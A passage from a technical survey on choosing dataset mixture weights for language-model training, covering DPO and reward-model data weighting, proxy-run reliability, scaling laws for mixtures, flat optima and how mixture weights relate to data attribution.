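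The weights depend on the targets as well as the data. Training a specialist for longer usually lowers its loss on its own pairs, which raises the generalist's excess loss and can increase that dataset's weight. If the generalist can match every specialist, all the excess losses and their gradients reach zero, so any weights satisfy the conditions. Corrado and colleagues think language models are usually flexible enough to do this. The final weights would then depend on the course of training. In the reweighting version, the logarithm of $q_i$ is the sum of dataset $i$'s past excess losses plus a constant shared by all datasets, so it reflects how far and for how long the generalist lagged behind that dataset's specialist.

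The published resampling rule favours weights proportional to excess loss, so two datasets with the same excess loss would get equal weights, however steeply their losses change. The multiplier interpretation therefore suits the reweighting version better, though it is still approximate there because language-model losses aren't convex and training stops early.

### UltraMix and selecting individual pairs

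Djuhera and colleagues built a DPO mixture called UltraMix without learning any dataset weights. They drew on five open preference datasets, the largest being Tülu 3's. A language model labelled each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model scored both answers. They kept pairs whose prompt was good and not very easy, and whose preferred answer scored higher than the other. They also removed duplicates and pairs whose preferred answer scored low relative to the rest of its dataset, with a stricter cutoff for code.

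This left 170,000 pairs, which improved the average but did worse than the Tülu 3 data on coding and instruction following. Djuhera and colleagues then added 17,000 maths and coding pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs. The final mixture is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 data and outperformed it on all eight models tested, by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 points over 14 benchmarks. Because they revised the mixture after looking at these benchmarks, the gains may be somewhat smaller on new tests.

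UltraMix's mixture weights are a by-product of the cutoffs and later additions. The share of each task is also unclear. Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs should have raised their combined share from 42% to 47%, but the published table shows a fall to 37%.

Nobody has compared UltraMix and AutoMixAlign directly, and their results come from different models and datasets. UltraMix's filtering can remove individual mislabeled pairs, which AutoMixAlign's dataset weights can't do because they apply to good and bad pairs alike. But the filter scores each pair separately, so it can't account for a model having already had enough coding data or for conflicts between two good datasets. A developer could filter first and then learn weights for the remaining data.

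### Weights for reward-model training sets

AutoMixAlign appears to be the only published method that learns one weight per preference dataset for DPO, and no equivalent seems to exist for training a separate reward model. The closest methods either set dataset weights with a hand-written rule or learn a weight for every example.

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-billion-parameter model to judge answers, using 102 tasks built from human ratings. They weighted the tasks with a hand-written rule. They briefly fine-tuned a partly trained model on each task and rated the effect on each category of RewardBench, a test of reward models, from harmful (−1) to helpful (+2). They then sorted the tasks into groups and gave each group a fixed weight, chosen largely by intuition.

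The resulting model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 86.0% for a model trained with weights based on dataset size (with a cap), and used about 1/25 as many training examples. But Vu and colleagues tuned the weights on RewardBench itself, and the new model did worse on seven of the other 11 benchmarks. They scored higher, 87.8%, by training the size-weighted model for 50 more steps on equal amounts of four hand-picked datasets.

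*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learns a weight for each preference pair. The method trains a reward model for a segment of the run, usually 5% to 10%, and differentiates through all of the segment's steps to find how each pair's weight affects the loss on a small, trusted target set. It then updates the weights and continues training, restarting from the original model after each full run. Differentiating through only one or a few steps gave significantly worse results, which suggests that one-step gradient methods may also miss useful information when they weight whole datasets.

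In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model with 500 million parameters on about 156,000 human preferences from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For a target set of science, maths and coding questions, learned weights lowered the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. In another test, they mixed 45,000 human-labelled pairs with 110,000 labelled by a language model, whose labels matched human ones 68% of the time. The unweighted mixture did worse than the human labels alone, but with learned weights it did better than either source.

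Weights can also be chosen to improve something other than the loss. Driss and colleagues wanted a reward model whose average scores would rank chatbots in the same order as human votes. Over nine splits of the data, the median rank correlation was 0.83 without weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to lower the loss, and 0.95 with weights chosen to improve a smooth approximation of the ranking. Training a model directly on that approximation worked much worse than ordinary training, so the approximation was useful only for choosing the weights. A developer could use a similar approach when DPO loss is a poor guide to behaviour.

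Driss and colleagues also trained a simple rule to weight new data, which predicts a pair's weight from numerical representations of its text. A rule learned with the small model improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, including when most of the training pairs were new. The rule would assign one weight to each dataset if its only input were the name of the source dataset, but they did not test that version.

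## Whether learned weights hold up across scales, repeats and benchmarks

Nearly every method so far learns its weights in trial runs that use a smaller model, fewer tokens, or a validation loss in place of benchmark scores, then applies them in a different setting. The weights are useful only if they beat a rule of thumb in the new setting by more than the random variation between runs. Most of the evidence on this comes from pretraining.

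### Proxy runs and the learning rate

Pretraining researchers usually train all their proxy models with the same learning rate, so that only the data differs. But the team training the final model normally tunes the learning rate to its chosen data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this mismatch can change which dataset looks better. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a web-text collection, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version performed better at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

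They explain this with a single step of gradient descent. With learning rate $\eta$, the step changes the validation loss by roughly

$$-\eta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 c,$$

where $a$ is the inner product of the training and validation gradients, and $c$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Suppose one dataset has $a=1$ and $c=10$, and another has $a=0.8$ and $c=2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 compared with 0.0079. At 0.1 the second does, by 0.07 compared with 0.05.

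The proposed remedy is to train proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, so that the curvature term hardly matters. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested it on 23 data recipes, tuning the target model separately for each. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small proxies and a larger GPT-2 model was below 0.75. At rates below $10^{-4}$, it was above 0.92 for proxies from all three model families tested.

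The one-step argument explains why rankings change with the learning rate, but not why the ranking at a tiny rate should be correct. In the example above, if each dataset gets its own best learning rate, the second lowers the loss by 0.16 and the first by only 0.05, so the ranking at a tiny rate is wrong. The support for using a tiny rate therefore comes from the experiments and from a proof for a much simpler kind of model. Only ten of the 23 recipes change the mixture of sources, and six of those drop one source entirely. The other 13 differ in corpus, filtering or duplicate removal. A high correlation across such varied recipes doesn't show that a proxy can correctly rank two mixtures as similar as 20% and 25% maths.

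All these runs made a single pass over their data. In fine-tuning, a tiny learning rate would keep the model close to its starting point, so the ranking would mostly reflect gradient alignment at that point. A dataset that the full run overfits could therefore look harmless. Wang, Wu and colleagues leave training with repeated data as an open problem.

### How the best mixture moves with model size

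Even a perfectly measured proxy can give the wrong weights if larger models need a different mixture. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same mixture of maths and general knowledge. Moving from the small model to the large one lowered the maths loss 2.4 times as much as moving from small to medium, and the knowledge loss 4.3 times as much. Relative to the step from small to medium, the step from medium to large therefore helped knowledge much more than maths.

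Their scaling law lets model size interact with the mixture. In the simplest case, where each dataset teaches its own separate kind of content, a model of size $M$ has validation loss

$$L(w,M) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{w_i^{\alpha_i}M^{\beta_i}}.$$

If all the $\beta_i$ are equal, the best mixture is the same at every model size. Otherwise, larger models do best with a greater share of the datasets whose loss falls slowly with model size. For example, suppose two hypothetical datasets have $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta$ equal to 0.2 and 0.4, and a small model does best with an equal mix. The first dataset should then make up 58% of the mixture for a model eight times as large, and 67% for one 100 times as large.

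Li, Gu and Zhang fitted their law to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active per token) and tested it on a model with eight times as many total and active parameters. The law improved benchmark results by up to 3% over earlier methods and used about half as much compute for the search. Predictions were best when they concentrated trial runs on the smallest and largest proxy models. These results are for mid-training.

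*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why the best pretraining mixture changes with model size and the amount of data. It treats a dataset as a collection of skills, a few very common and most of them rare. Datasets share the common skills, such as grammar, but have their own rare ones. A small model has room for only some of the rare skills, so raising one dataset's weight makes the model learn that dataset's rare skills at the expense of another's. A larger model has room for more of both. The amount of data matters too, because the model makes larger errors on skills it has seen only a few times, which favours extra weight on harder datasets. With parameters fitted to small runs, the theory predicted effective mixtures for larger ones.

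The test closest to fine-tuning is in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, by Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026). They trained models on simple reasoning tasks until every skill reached a required level, and measured how many tokens this took. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with equal mixture weights needed about 100,000 tokens per run, which would be far too few for a model trained from scratch. RegMix weights found with a 70-million-parameter proxy saved 40% of these tokens, or 24% after counting the search. Searching longer on the small model kept improving the small model's score but did not consistently improve the large model's.

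Choi and colleagues had more success transferring a schedule. They recorded how the weights changed while the small model trained, then replayed the sequence on the large model, starting from the point that best matched the large model's early progress. Over eight runs, this saved 39% of the training tokens. In a second test, on exam subjects, averaging the schedule into one fixed mixture or reversing its order removed most of the saving.

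### Short runs repeat small datasets too rarely

Shortening a proxy run causes a different error, because at the same weights, a run one sixteenth as long repeats each dataset one sixteenth as often. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how far this shifts the best pretraining mixture. They mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles (WikiText) with a web crawl large enough that no run repeated it. The full run was 3.74 billion tokens long, and the objective was loss on unseen WikiText articles.

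For the model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best full-length run used 15% WikiText, which amounts to 4.8 passes over the dataset. In the shorter runs, the same weight gives only 0.3 passes. The mixture that scored best in those runs was 100% WikiText, which takes just two passes. Using that mixture in the full-length run would mean training on the same articles 32 times.

Shrinking the datasets by the same factor as the run fixes this by keeping the number of passes over them the same. The table shows the best share of WikiText in each kind of run.

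| Model parameters | Full run | Short run, all articles | Short run, 1/16 of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 75% | 100% | 20% |
| 124M | 35% | 100% | 15% |
| 345M | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 1.17B | 15% | 100% | 5% |

Matching the repetition cut the error for the largest model from 85 percentage points to 10. With medical abstracts in place of WikiText, the error fell from 70 points to 15. For the smallest model, matching the repetition increased the error. Its best full-length run went through WikiText about 24 times, and a sixteenth of the articles contained too little text to learn from when repeated that often.

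The corrected short run's 10-point error is still large, because it recommends 5% WikiText when the best share for the full run is 15%. In the full-length tests, even 10% WikiText gave a loss 0.08 higher than 15% did, about ten times the largest difference Zhou and colleagues found between random seeds. Each corrected run uses about 6% of the full run's tokens, but a developer needs one for every mixture tried, so a search over ten mixtures would use about 62%.

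This problem is worse in fine-tuning, because the datasets are smaller and vary more in size. At a weight of 1%, training would make 28 passes over the 290,000 tokens of summarization data in the Portuguese collection described earlier. A proxy run one sixteenth as long would make fewer than two passes and might show no overfitting. Shrinking the dataset by the same factor would leave about 18,000 tokens. In Tülu 2, the same reduction would take one source from 140 examples to nine.

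Developers could instead keep the full number of examples and save compute by fine-tuning a smaller model. This preserves the repetition, but it assumes that small and large models tolerate repetition equally well. The models in the table did not, but they were trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models may differ less, but Zhou and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

### Why different mixtures can score almost the same

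Even with a perfect proxy, the best weights can be hard to identify because many others do nearly as well. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, calls this the flat maximum effect. His example is a weighted sum of several measurements, such as facts about a loan applicant, with non-negative weights that sum to one. If the measurements are on the same scale and strongly correlated, the choice of weights makes little difference.

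Hand derives that the correlation between the equally weighted score and any other weighted score is at least the smallest row average of the measurements' correlation matrix. With four measurements whose pairwise correlations are all 0.8, each row average is $(1+0.8+0.8+0.8)/4 = 0.85$, so even a score that puts all its weight on one measurement has a correlation of at least 0.85 with the equally weighted score.

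Dataset weights affect the model through training, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. MixMin comes closest to the theorem's setting because it averages the predictions of separately trained experts. But there is a similar reason to expect flatness when datasets teach overlapping skills, because moving weight between them changes little of what the model learns. This is consistent with the ADMIRE-BayesOpt experiments, where scores for the 76 Tülu 3 mixtures varied by only about three points.

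Zhou and colleagues tested for near-ties in their largest model by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling, the validation text. On WikiText, the 15% mixture scored 0.005 better than the 20% mixture, but the 95% interval ran from 0.014 better to 0.005 worse, so the test could not separate the two. On the medical abstracts, the test did separate the best mixture from both its neighbours.

These intervals account for the choice of validation text but not for variation in training. The sweep is also surprisingly uneven in places. Going from 30% to 25% WikiText raised the loss by 0.12, and going from 25% to 20% lowered it by 0.19. Both changes are far larger than the differences between seeds, which were at most 0.0085 in the ten configurations Zhou and colleagues repeated. They did not repeat the 25% run, so the bump could come from the training setup or from an occasional bad run. A fitted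 curve would smooth over the bump, but a search that picked the best run could choose a mixture on the wrong side of it.

### From measurement error to error in the weights

Suppose the weight of one dataset varies while the others keep their relative shares. If $w^*$ is the best weight, the loss near it is roughly a parabola,

$$J(w) \approx J(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(w-w^*)^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature. If the tests cannot separate losses closer than $\delta$, every weight within

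$$\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{h}}$$

of $w^*$ looks equally good. The square root makes small measurement errors expensive.

Zhou and colleagues also mixed web text with both WikiText and the medical abstracts, which gives a real example. With 124 million parameters and the two smaller sources in equal amounts, the loss was 2.9230 at 40% web text, 2.9194 at 45% and 2.9212 at 50%. A parabola through these points has a curvature of about 2.2. Taking 0.0085 as the smallest detectable difference gives a range of nine percentage points on either side, so the best share of web text could be anywhere from 37% to 55%. The measurement error is only 0.3% of the loss. (The seed comparison used a larger model, so this range is approximate.)

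If, for example, moving a fine-tuning dataset's weight 20 percentage points from its best value lowers the average benchmark score by one point, the same formula gives the following ranges.

| Smallest detectable difference in score | Weights that look equally good |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | within 2 percentage points |
| 0.1 | within 6 |
| 0.25 | within 10 |
| 0.5 | within 14 |
| 1 | within 20 |

Averaging $n$ runs of each mixture divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, which divides the range of weights by only $n^{1/4}$. Halving the range therefore takes 16 runs per mixture.

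A performance model can estimate the best weight much more precisely by using runs far from the optimum, where differences in score are larger. In the same example, suppose there are three runs, one near the best weight and one 20 percentage points to each side. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the peak of a parabola through them has a standard deviation of only about 1.8 percentage points. This precision depends on the curve being a parabola over the whole 40-point range. If performance falls off faster on one side, as it would when the model starts to overfit a small dataset, the estimated peak moves away from the true one, and extra repeats won't correct it.

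With many datasets, the curvature also depends on which weights change. Performance may be best with 30% maths data overall but barely change with how that share is split between two similar maths datasets. If the curvature is a hundredth as large when weight moves between those two, the range of indistinguishable weights is ten times as wide. Two searches could then give these datasets very different weights and still produce equally good models.

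### Choosing different benchmarks

The best weights also depend on which benchmarks are averaged. Suppose a model does best at maths with 60% maths data and best at following instructions with 20%, and both scores fall off at the same rate away from those points. With one benchmark of each kind, the average is highest with 40% maths data. Adding a second, similar maths benchmark raises that share to 47%.

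The mixture also affects some benchmarks more than others. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares the UtiliMax weighting method with equal and proportional weights in pretraining. The table shows losses on answers to five benchmarks at the largest compute budget.

| Benchmark | UtiliMax | Equal | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
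| MBPP (coding) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Flores (translation) | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| ARC (science questions) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.40 |

The mixture makes a large difference on MATH and almost none on ARC. An average over many benchmarks like ARC would barely change with the mixture, even if the weights mattered a great deal for maths.

In Hand's data on 92,258 bank loans, a complex classifier at first predicted defaults better than a simple one, but its lead faded as the bank's customers changed. He argues that the fine details that produce a small lead are the least likely to persist. Mixture weights tuned for a last half-point on today's benchmarks could likewise lose their advantage when users' requests differ from those benchmarks.

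### Equal and proportional weights as baselines

In pretraining, equal weights are a strong baseline. In the table above, switching from proportional to equal weights achieves 88% of UtiliMax's improvement on MATH and 91% on Flores. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several learned weightings with equal weights (also called stratified sampling), training models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources. Every earlier method they tested, including DoReMi and DoGE, did worse than equal weights on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity.

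To find out why, they showed that the methods that adjust weights during training share one assumption, that the next loss on dataset $i$ is

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^t - b^t\sum_j A_{ij}^t w_j^t.$$

Here $A_{ij}^t$ measures how much training on dataset $j$ at step $t$ lowers the loss on dataset $i$, and $b^t$ is a scaling factor. The formula fits real runs well, but the methods use inaccurate values of $A$. DoReMi, for example, sets every entry with $i\neq j$ to zero and so ignores transfer between datasets. Aioli instead estimates $A$ from the losses of the current run. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, by an average of 0.27 points of perplexity.

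The comparison favoured equal weights from the start because its objective was the average loss over all sources. *TANDEM* proves that equal weights are hard to improve on for this objective unless there is overfitting to correct. Aioli was more useful for correcting weights learned in shorter runs. Adjusting those weights throughout the full run improved results in 28 of 30 cases, by an average of 1.2 points.

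Equal weights are less reliable in fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues found that they scored 1.9 to 4.9 points below proportional weights on Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, which they attribute to sampling some datasets too much and others too little. But Li and colleagues found that equal token shares for six broad skills beat the original Tülu 3 proportions on their two larger models. Whether equal weighting is a good baseline can therefore depend on how a developer divides the collection.

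If a learned mixture beats only equal weights, it may just be avoiding overfitting on tiny datasets. Comparing it with proportional weights and a cap on repeats would test this without any search. The baselines also need as much tuning as the new method. Hand warns that researchers can find their favourite method best only because they know how to get the most out of it.

### Which results come from repeated runs

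A difference in results between two mixtures means little unless we know how much results vary between runs on the same mixture. The table shows how many times several of the main comparisons repeated their training.

| Study | Kind of training | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 seeds per data recipe |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pretraining | Usually 1 run, with 3 seeds for ten configurations |
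| Choi and colleagues | Short training on specific skills | 8 seeds, or 3 for the RegMix comparison |
| *TANDEM* | SFT | 3 runs |
| Shin and colleagues | SFT | 3 runs |
| AutoMixAlign | DPO | 1 model per method |

Three runs can establish only a large gain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.5, so a one-point lead is only just convincing. Even eight runs can leave a lot of uncertainty. Choi and colleagues found an average percentage saving of 31% over their eight pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from 5% to 51%.

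Testing whether learned weights are stable requires repeating the search with new seeds and comparing both the weights and the final scores. Repeating only the final training run isn't enough, because three models trained on weights from one search would all share any mistake in that search. Similar scores from very different weights would point to a flat optimum, while different scores would mean that the search is unreliable.

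## What a dataset's weight says about its effect

Even if a search found the same weights every time, the weights by themselves would not show which dataset affected the model more. If a model trained on 40% maths data and 5% safety data, the answer depends on which behaviour the developer measures and which change to the data they have in mind.

### What attribution predicts

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat data attribution as a prediction problem. Let $w$ be a list of weights on the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure, and $\phi$ a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a test question. The measured behaviour is then a function of the weights,

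$$f(w) = \phi(\mathcal{A}(w)).$$

Finding $f(w)$ for new weights normally means training a new model. An attribution is a function $\hat f$ that is quick to compute and for which $\hat f(w) \approx f(w)$. The simplest kind is a straight line through the current weights $w_0$:

$$\hat f(w) = f(w_0) + \nabla f(w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In this version, each weight multiplies the loss of one training example, so a weight of zero removes the example. A developer can study a whole source dataset by giving all its examples the same multiplier. The slope for the dataset is then the sum of the slopes for its examples.

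A mixture weight is therefore an input to $f$, while an attribution describes how $f$ responds when the input changes. For example, *WARP* (2026) tries to recover a finished model's training mixture. Even if it succeeded perfectly, we would learn how much of each dataset the model trained on, but not how the model would have behaved with less of one of them.

A slope is also accurate only for small changes. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on three instruction sets and removed a random 1% of the examples, their predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the losses after retraining. The predictions got worse as they removed more. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on image classification, and the correlation fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed, though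 it stayed above 0.99 for a small fine-tuned language model. Removing an entire source dataset is usually a much larger change than removing 1% or 5% of the examples, and the examples removed aren't a random sample.

### The best case for reading weights as effects

There is one sense in which the best weights do measure effects. Suppose a run has a budget of $N$ tokens, the best mixture uses every dataset, and the objective is a loss. As with the scaling law for fine-tuning, one more token must then lower the loss by the same amount, $\lambda$, whichever dataset it comes from, or swapping tokens between datasets would improve the mixture. Enlarging dataset $i$ by 1% adds $0.01\,w_iN$ tokens, so it lowers the loss by about

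$$0.01\,\lambda N w_i.$$

Since $\lambda$ and $N$ are the same for every dataset, the effect is proportional to the weight. A dataset with 40% of the mixture has eight times the effect of one with 5%. A useless dataset should therefore get little or no weight. ScaleBiO found this for answers consisting of a full stop, though its mixture for Gemma included a lot of supposedly irrelevant data.

The result assumes that the extra 1% makes the run longer. If the budget stays fixed, the added tokens replace tokens of equal value, so the effect on the objective is zero to first order. At the best mixture, small shifts of weight have almost no effect, whatever the weights are, which is one reason optima look flat.

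The link between weight and effect is tightest when returns are logarithmic. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, assume that a model's score changes by $\theta_i \log w_i$ as the weight of dataset $i$ changes. If all the returns $\theta_i$ are positive, the best weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j \theta_j},$$

and the weights are simply the returns rescaled to sum to one. The method gives datasets with negative returns a weight of zero. Tang and colleagues estimated the returns from 512 fine-tuning runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, using five skills from Tülu 3, and applied the resulting weights to a model with 7 billion parameters. It averaged 61.8 on the development benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for equal weights. On the unseen benchmarks equal weights were slightly ahead, 49.6 to 49.1.

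The returns also depended on the rest of the data. In the fitted model, maths, coding and safety data lowered the score when the pool of examples was poorly written and contained little complex reasoning, but raised it when writing quality and reasoning complexity were both moderate. So even in this favourable case, a weight describes a dataset as part of one particular pool.

### Why weights do not rank datasets by effect per token

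Under the equal-value condition, one more token from a dataset with 83% of the weight is worth exactly as much at the best mixture as one more token from a dataset with 17%. The dataset with 17% can still be worth far more, both per token on average and as a whole, so a larger weight doesn't show that a dataset is more valuable.

Take an invented example in which the benchmark score rises by

$$a\left(1-2^{-n/h}\right)$$

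after $n$ million tokens of a dataset. The most the dataset can add is $a$ points, and every $h$ million tokens close half of the remaining gap. Let maths have $a=10$ and $h=10$, and safety $a=16$ and $h=1$. With a budget of 48 million tokens, the best mixture is as follows.

| | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40M | 8M |
| Weight | 83% | 17% |
| Gain per million tokens at the margin | 0.043 | 0.043 |
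| Gain from enlarging the dataset by 1% | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Average gain per million tokens | 0.23 | 2.0 |
| Points lost if the other dataset takes all its tokens | 9.3 | 15.7 |

Maths has five times the weight of safety, and enlarging the maths set by 1% has five times the effect of enlarging the safety set by 1%. But removing the safety set does far more damage than removing the maths set, because the model learns so much from the first few million safety tokens. Maths gets most of the training tokens because the model learns it slowly.

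This pattern becomes stronger in longer runs. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) derives that, as the token budget grows, the best mixture shifts weight from datasets whose benefit runs out quickly to the one on which the model improves most slowly. In an example with two datasets from *AutoScale*, the best split is 50/50 for a run of 200 units of data, 60/40 for 500 and 69/31 for 1,300. The datasets stay the same, so the larger weight can't be a fixed property of the first one.

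### What a weight of zero means

Li and colleagues' theorem implies that a dataset with zero weight may still help, but a small increase in its weight would help no more than the same increase for a dataset already in use.

Suppose the developer in the example above also has a science set with $a=0.5$ and $h=10$. Its first tokens would raise the score by 0.035 points per million, less than the 0.043 from additional maths or safety tokens, so the best weight for science is zero. Yet adding 8 million science tokens to the run would raise the score by 0.2 points. As the budget grows, additional maths and safety tokens raise the score by less, and the science set gets a positive weight once the budget exceeds about 51.5 million tokens.

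The assumed returns can also decide which datasets get zero. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, a pretraining method, keep attributions and weights apart. They fit a linear function to the results of many proxy runs and treat its coefficients as the attributions, measured relative to the average dataset. They then convert these into weights in a separate step, with a limit $u_i$ on each dataset to prevent repetition. For a dataset with a positive attribution $\beta_i$, the weight is

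$$w_i=\min\left(u_i,\;(\beta_i/\omega)^{1/r}\right),$$

where $\omega$ makes the weights sum to one and $r$ sets how quickly returns diminish. Setting $r=1$ gives logarithmic returns, and as $r$ approaches zero every extra token of a dataset becomes equally valuable. The table applies this to four invented datasets, each with a limit of 60%.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 3 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
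| Weight with $r=1$ | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Weight with $r=\tfrac12$ | 60% | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| Weight with constant returns | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, C and D have the same weight, although one is better than average and the other far worse. The weights of A and B partly reflect the limit, which depends on each dataset's size.

This happened in one of the LinMix experiments, which chose among 24 web topics to improve a test of common sense. With constant returns, the mixture included only a handful of topics. Switching to logarithmic returns kept four topics at their limits, including health and food, and added four others, including games and fashion, whose attributions had already been positive. The change also improved the results. The simpler law in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* behaves like the last row of the table, giving as much weight as possible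 to the datasets with the largest coefficients and the minimum to the rest. By contrast, UtiliMax, described in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, penalizes concentrated mixtures, which pulls the weights together regardless of the datasets' estimated usefulness.

### Datasets that can replace each other

Suppose the maths data in the running example comes in two interchangeable collections. The score depends only on their total of 40 million tokens, so splits of 83% and 0%, 42% and 42%, or 20% and 63% are equally good. A search will return one of these, and the choice may depend on a random seed or where the search began.

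As in ablations by hand, removing one collection at a time would not show that maths data matters. The score stays the same if the other collection takes its tokens, even if the removed one had 83% of the weight, but removing both lowers it by 9.3 points. (If the collections are small, repetition favours using both, so the split is no longer arbitrary.)

For each dataset, the scaling law of Li and colleagues pools all the others, so a second maths set counts as no better a substitute for the first than code or safety data. The objective also adds up one validation loss per dataset, so splitting a dataset in two makes its subject count twice. With the parameters fitted to Llama 3.2 3B and the small transfer term ignored, the weight on maths is 24%. Listing the same maths data as two datasets would raise their combined weight to 39%, an increase that only reflects how the developer organised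 the list.

### An average hides the separate behaviours

Developers usually choose weights to improve an average, but they often want to know about one behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues arrange attributions in a matrix with one row for each measurement and one column for each piece of training data. An average objective uses only the average of the rows. The invented example below shows the change in points per million extra tokens at the best mixture for two behaviours.

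| | General | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The averages are equal, as the best mixture requires. But safety data has by far the largest effect on both behaviours, and the two effects almost cancel in the average. A developer who sees only the average and the weights cannot discover this.

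In the CausalMix experiments, Tang and colleagues compared their method with a version that ignored the quality and difficulty of the data pool. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples with each set of weights. The average scores were similar, 33.9 for the full method and 33.3 for the simpler version, but the results on individual skills differed much more. The full method scored higher on safety (50.9 against 36.4) and lower on coding (27.8 against 33.4) and maths (23.6 against 30.0).

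### What happened to each skill in Tülu 3

Li and colleagues' reweighting of Tülu 3 allows a rough check on real data. For Llama 3.1 70B, they published the weight, validation perplexity and a matching benchmark score for each of six skills. Each cell below gives the value with the original mixture, then with the calculated one.

| Skill | Weight | Perplexity | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
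| General | 16.42% → 19.26% | 3.527 → 3.409 | 47.7 → 53.8 |
| Knowledge recall | 5.77% → 16.92% | 1.880 → 1.774 | 75.4 → 76.5 |
| Maths | 57.77% → 12.81% | 1.290 → 1.374 | 86.1 → 80.4 |
| Code | 13.33% → 10.10% | 1.681 → 1.638 | 44.5 → 68.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 2.05% → 15.63% | 2.167 → 2.056 | 65.3 → 51.2 |
| Safety | 4.65% → 25.25% | 2.214 → 2.231 | 47.4 → 52.7 |

Maths lost more than three quarters of its weight and, roughly as one would expect, its perplexity rose by 6.5% and its benchmark score fell by 5.7 points. Safety's perplexity also rose slightly, even though its weight went from the second smallest to the largest. Code lost about a quarter of its weight, but its perplexity and benchmark score both improved.

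Repetition may explain the safety result. The 70B model was trained on 5.4 times as many safety tokens as with the original mixture, and the formula overestimates the value of repeated tokens. The two smaller models did better. Safety perplexity fell by 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 8% for Qwen2.5 32B, but the published weights are only for the 70B model.

The safety benchmark score rose by 5.3 points, but that isn't strong evidence for the extra safety data either, because the score averages a toxicity test and a truthfulness test, and neither directly measures refusals. The score also doesn't rise steadily with the safety weight. Li and colleagues tried four mixtures on the 70B model, and safety weights of 4.65%, 6.04%, 16.67% and 25.25% gave scores of 47.4, 51.8, 49.0 and 52.7. On precise instruction following, the mixture with the least data for that skill, 2.05%, scored 14 points higher than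 any of the others.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of one dataset, because all six weights changed together. The code score may have risen because the model trained on less maths, or on more general instructions, or for some unrelated reason. To find the effect of the safety set, Li and colleagues would have had to change its weight, keep the other five in the same proportions relative to each other, and train again.

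### A medical model trained mostly on general data

A smaller experiment in the same paper has only two datasets and one target, which avoids most of these complications. Li and colleagues wanted a model that answers medical questions, and measured validation loss only on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. For a budget of 10 million tokens, their method gave a mixture of 67.7% general instructions and only 32.3% medical questions.

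| | Recommended mixture | All medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.42 | 5.48 |
| Accuracy | 76.8% | 76.4% |

The general instruction set has two thirds of the weight, but its leave-one-dataset-out effect is close to zero. Replacing all of the general data with medical data lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points, which is two questions if the test used the standard set of 500. The weights therefore don't show that general instructions mattered twice as much as medical data. Li and colleagues did not train on general data alone, so the effect of leaving out the medical set is unknown and could be much larger.

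It is also unclear how the method arrived at 67.7%. In the published formula, $x$ tokens of general data are worth $kx^\alpha$ medical tokens, so the best amount satisfies

$$k\alpha x^{\alpha-1}=1.$$

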